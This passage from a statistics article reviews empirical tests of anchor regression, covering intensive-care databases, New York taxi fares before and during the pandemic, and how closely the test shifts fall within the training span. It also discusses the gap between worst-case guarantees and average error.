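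Location probably also affects house prices directly. The model allows this if the effect is linear and if latitude and longitude move the inputs in two different directions. But the value of being near the coast or a large city is unlikely to be linear in latitude and longitude.

### New hospitals

In the intensive-care study, Londschien and colleagues designated six of the nine databases as core. Two come from Boston, one from 207 hospitals across the United States, and one each from Amsterdam, Switzerland and Salzburg. To test on a core database, they trained on the other five. Because they expected the remaining three databases to differ most, they used them only for testing in the main experiments. These three cover 12 hospitals around Chicago, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital.

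The authors compared linear anchor regression and a version based on boosted trees with the same methods at γ = 1, which amounts to ordinary training. The environments were the databases. For predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the gains in mean squared error were small:

| Method | Test databases | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | United States, Switzerland, older Boston data, Chicago | About 1% |
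| Boosted trees | Children's hospital | About 3% |
| Linear | Salzburg, suspected infections, children's hospital | About 1–3% |

Small percentages can still matter. The paper estimates how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model on its own data. For several databases, a suitable anchor penalty roughly doubled this number. The paper concludes that the method helps most where the new hospital differs most. But the gain on this scale was relatively small for the children's hospital, which was clearly the most different, and fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match the imported model.

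**Choosing γ.** These gains require a good value of γ, which is hard to find without outcomes from the new hospital. Cross-validation that held out one training database at a time typically gave a value between 1 and 4. The paper describes this range as reasonable for the core databases but too small for the other three. Knowing the size of the shift in advance may not help much either. In the linear models, making the ordinary regularisation ten times stronger cut the best γ to about a tenth, so the best γ depends on more than how far the new hospital has shifted.

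**Choosing Z.** Londschien and colleagues also replaced the database label with other variables, including diagnosis codes and patient identifiers. Linear anchor regression could still improve predictions of lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in Salzburg, in Chicago and at the children's hospital. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes are not exogenous. The researchers take this improvement as evidence that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions. But the penalty may partly work as general regularisation, in which case the gains are weaker evidence for the theory of shifts.

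**Adding local patients.** With outcomes from only a few local patients, the imported model performed best unchanged. With more patients, refitting it to them was better, and with enough patients, a model trained only on local data was best. For the core databases other than Salzburg, the imported data helped as much as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For predicting lactate or creatinine at the children's hospital, they helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients.

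### Taxi fares before and during the pandemic

Londschien tested CVaR anchor regression, which is designed for rare but large shifts, on New York taxi trips. The model predicted the logarithm of the total amount paid from distance, duration, time of day and a few other variables. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the pandemic.

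The study compared values of γ and α, where α = 1 is ordinary anchor regression and a smaller α concentrates the penalty on the zones with the largest mean residuals. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst 10% of zones without much change in the overall average. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks.

Londschien highlights fits with similar average errors on the April data, so selecting them required test outcomes. This is a fair way to compare the methods' trade-offs, but an analyst in July 2019 could not have selected fits this way. For the neural networks, he used held-out July trips to decide when to stop training.

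A smaller α also makes the estimates more variable, which matters less with millions of trips than in a small study. In simulations of three constructed examples, a smaller α reduced the typical test error when there were at least 1,000 observations, but with fewer it could increase the error in one of the examples.

### Whether the test environments left the training span

We can tell roughly what each study tests by comparing its number of inputs with the number of directions that differences in training means can reveal.

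| Data | Inputs | Directions revealed by differences in means |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 3 | 1 |
| California housing | 7 | At most 2 |
| Intensive care | 100–200 | At most 4 or 5 |
| New York taxis | About 25 | Probably all |

In the gene study, the unseen knockouts very likely shift the inputs in new directions, since the training knockout reveals only one direction. But suppressing one gene can change the activity of the others, so two knockouts may shift the inputs in partly the same direction.

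The housing study tests larger shifts in familiar directions if latitude and longitude affect the inputs linearly. If their effect is nonlinear, moving to a new region can shift the inputs in directions that never occurred in training.

The intensive-care study is the most likely to involve new shift directions. With five or six training databases, a shift in a random direction would have only about 2–5% of its squared length in the span of the differences between the databases' means. Real differences between hospitals are not random, and some probably recur, such as how often staff take certain measurements. But a children's hospital very likely also differs from the adult units in ways that those units do not differ from each other.

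With 261 zones, the taxi data probably cover every direction in input space. The pandemic could still have changed what people paid for the same trip, for instance by changing how they tipped. Anchor regression covers such changes only if inputs and outcome differed between zones in similar combinations in July.

All four studies have the test inputs, so researchers could check part of this by estimating S from the training data and calculating how much of the difference in mean inputs lies outside it. None of the studies reports this calculation for its real data. The calculation would not detect direct changes to the outcome, but it would show whether a poor result comes from a new direction or from a larger shift in a familiar one.

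### Average results and worst-case guarantees

Average results can favour a method with a poor worst case. In the dosing example with a bounded effect, least squares has an error of 0.75 under a large new shift if the second drug raises the outcome and 36.75 if it lowers it. The predictor that ignores the second dose has an error of 10.75 in both cases. If nine out of ten drugs raise the outcome and one lowers it, least squares has a much lower average error, 4.35 compared with 10.75, although its largest error is more than three times that of the other predictor.

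The theory therefore did not imply that the worst-case robust predictor would have the lowest average error in the gene study. That it did suggests that, for these genes, correlations among unperturbed cells often poorly predict what happens after a new knockout.

A more direct test of a worst-case theorem would be to calculate the error bound from the training data and check whether the error in any new environment exceeds it. If the new shift is within the stated limits and the sample is large, a violation means some other assumption is wrong. For the boosted control function, the theorem even predicts the same error in every region. Gnecco and colleagues measured its error in both the training and test regions, but used the results to compare methods, not to test this prediction.

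Differences in noise make such tests harder to interpret. Londschien and colleagues found that errors varied much more between databases than between values of γ. The database with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift, because outcomes at some hospitals are harder to predict. The taxi study has a similar problem, since its worst zones may include some where fares are unusually variable. A zone's error combines the squared mean residual, which the method penalises across zones, with the variance of the residuals, which can be high without any shift.

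This distinction also helps explain why least squares is often hard to beat. If environments differ only in their means and the linear model holds, raising γ above 1 can reduce the error at a new hospital by at most the squared mean residual of least squares there, because a larger γ never reduces the rest of the error. For example, if least squares has a mean squared error of 1 and a mean residual of 0.1 at the new hospital, anchor regression can reduce the error by at most 1%.
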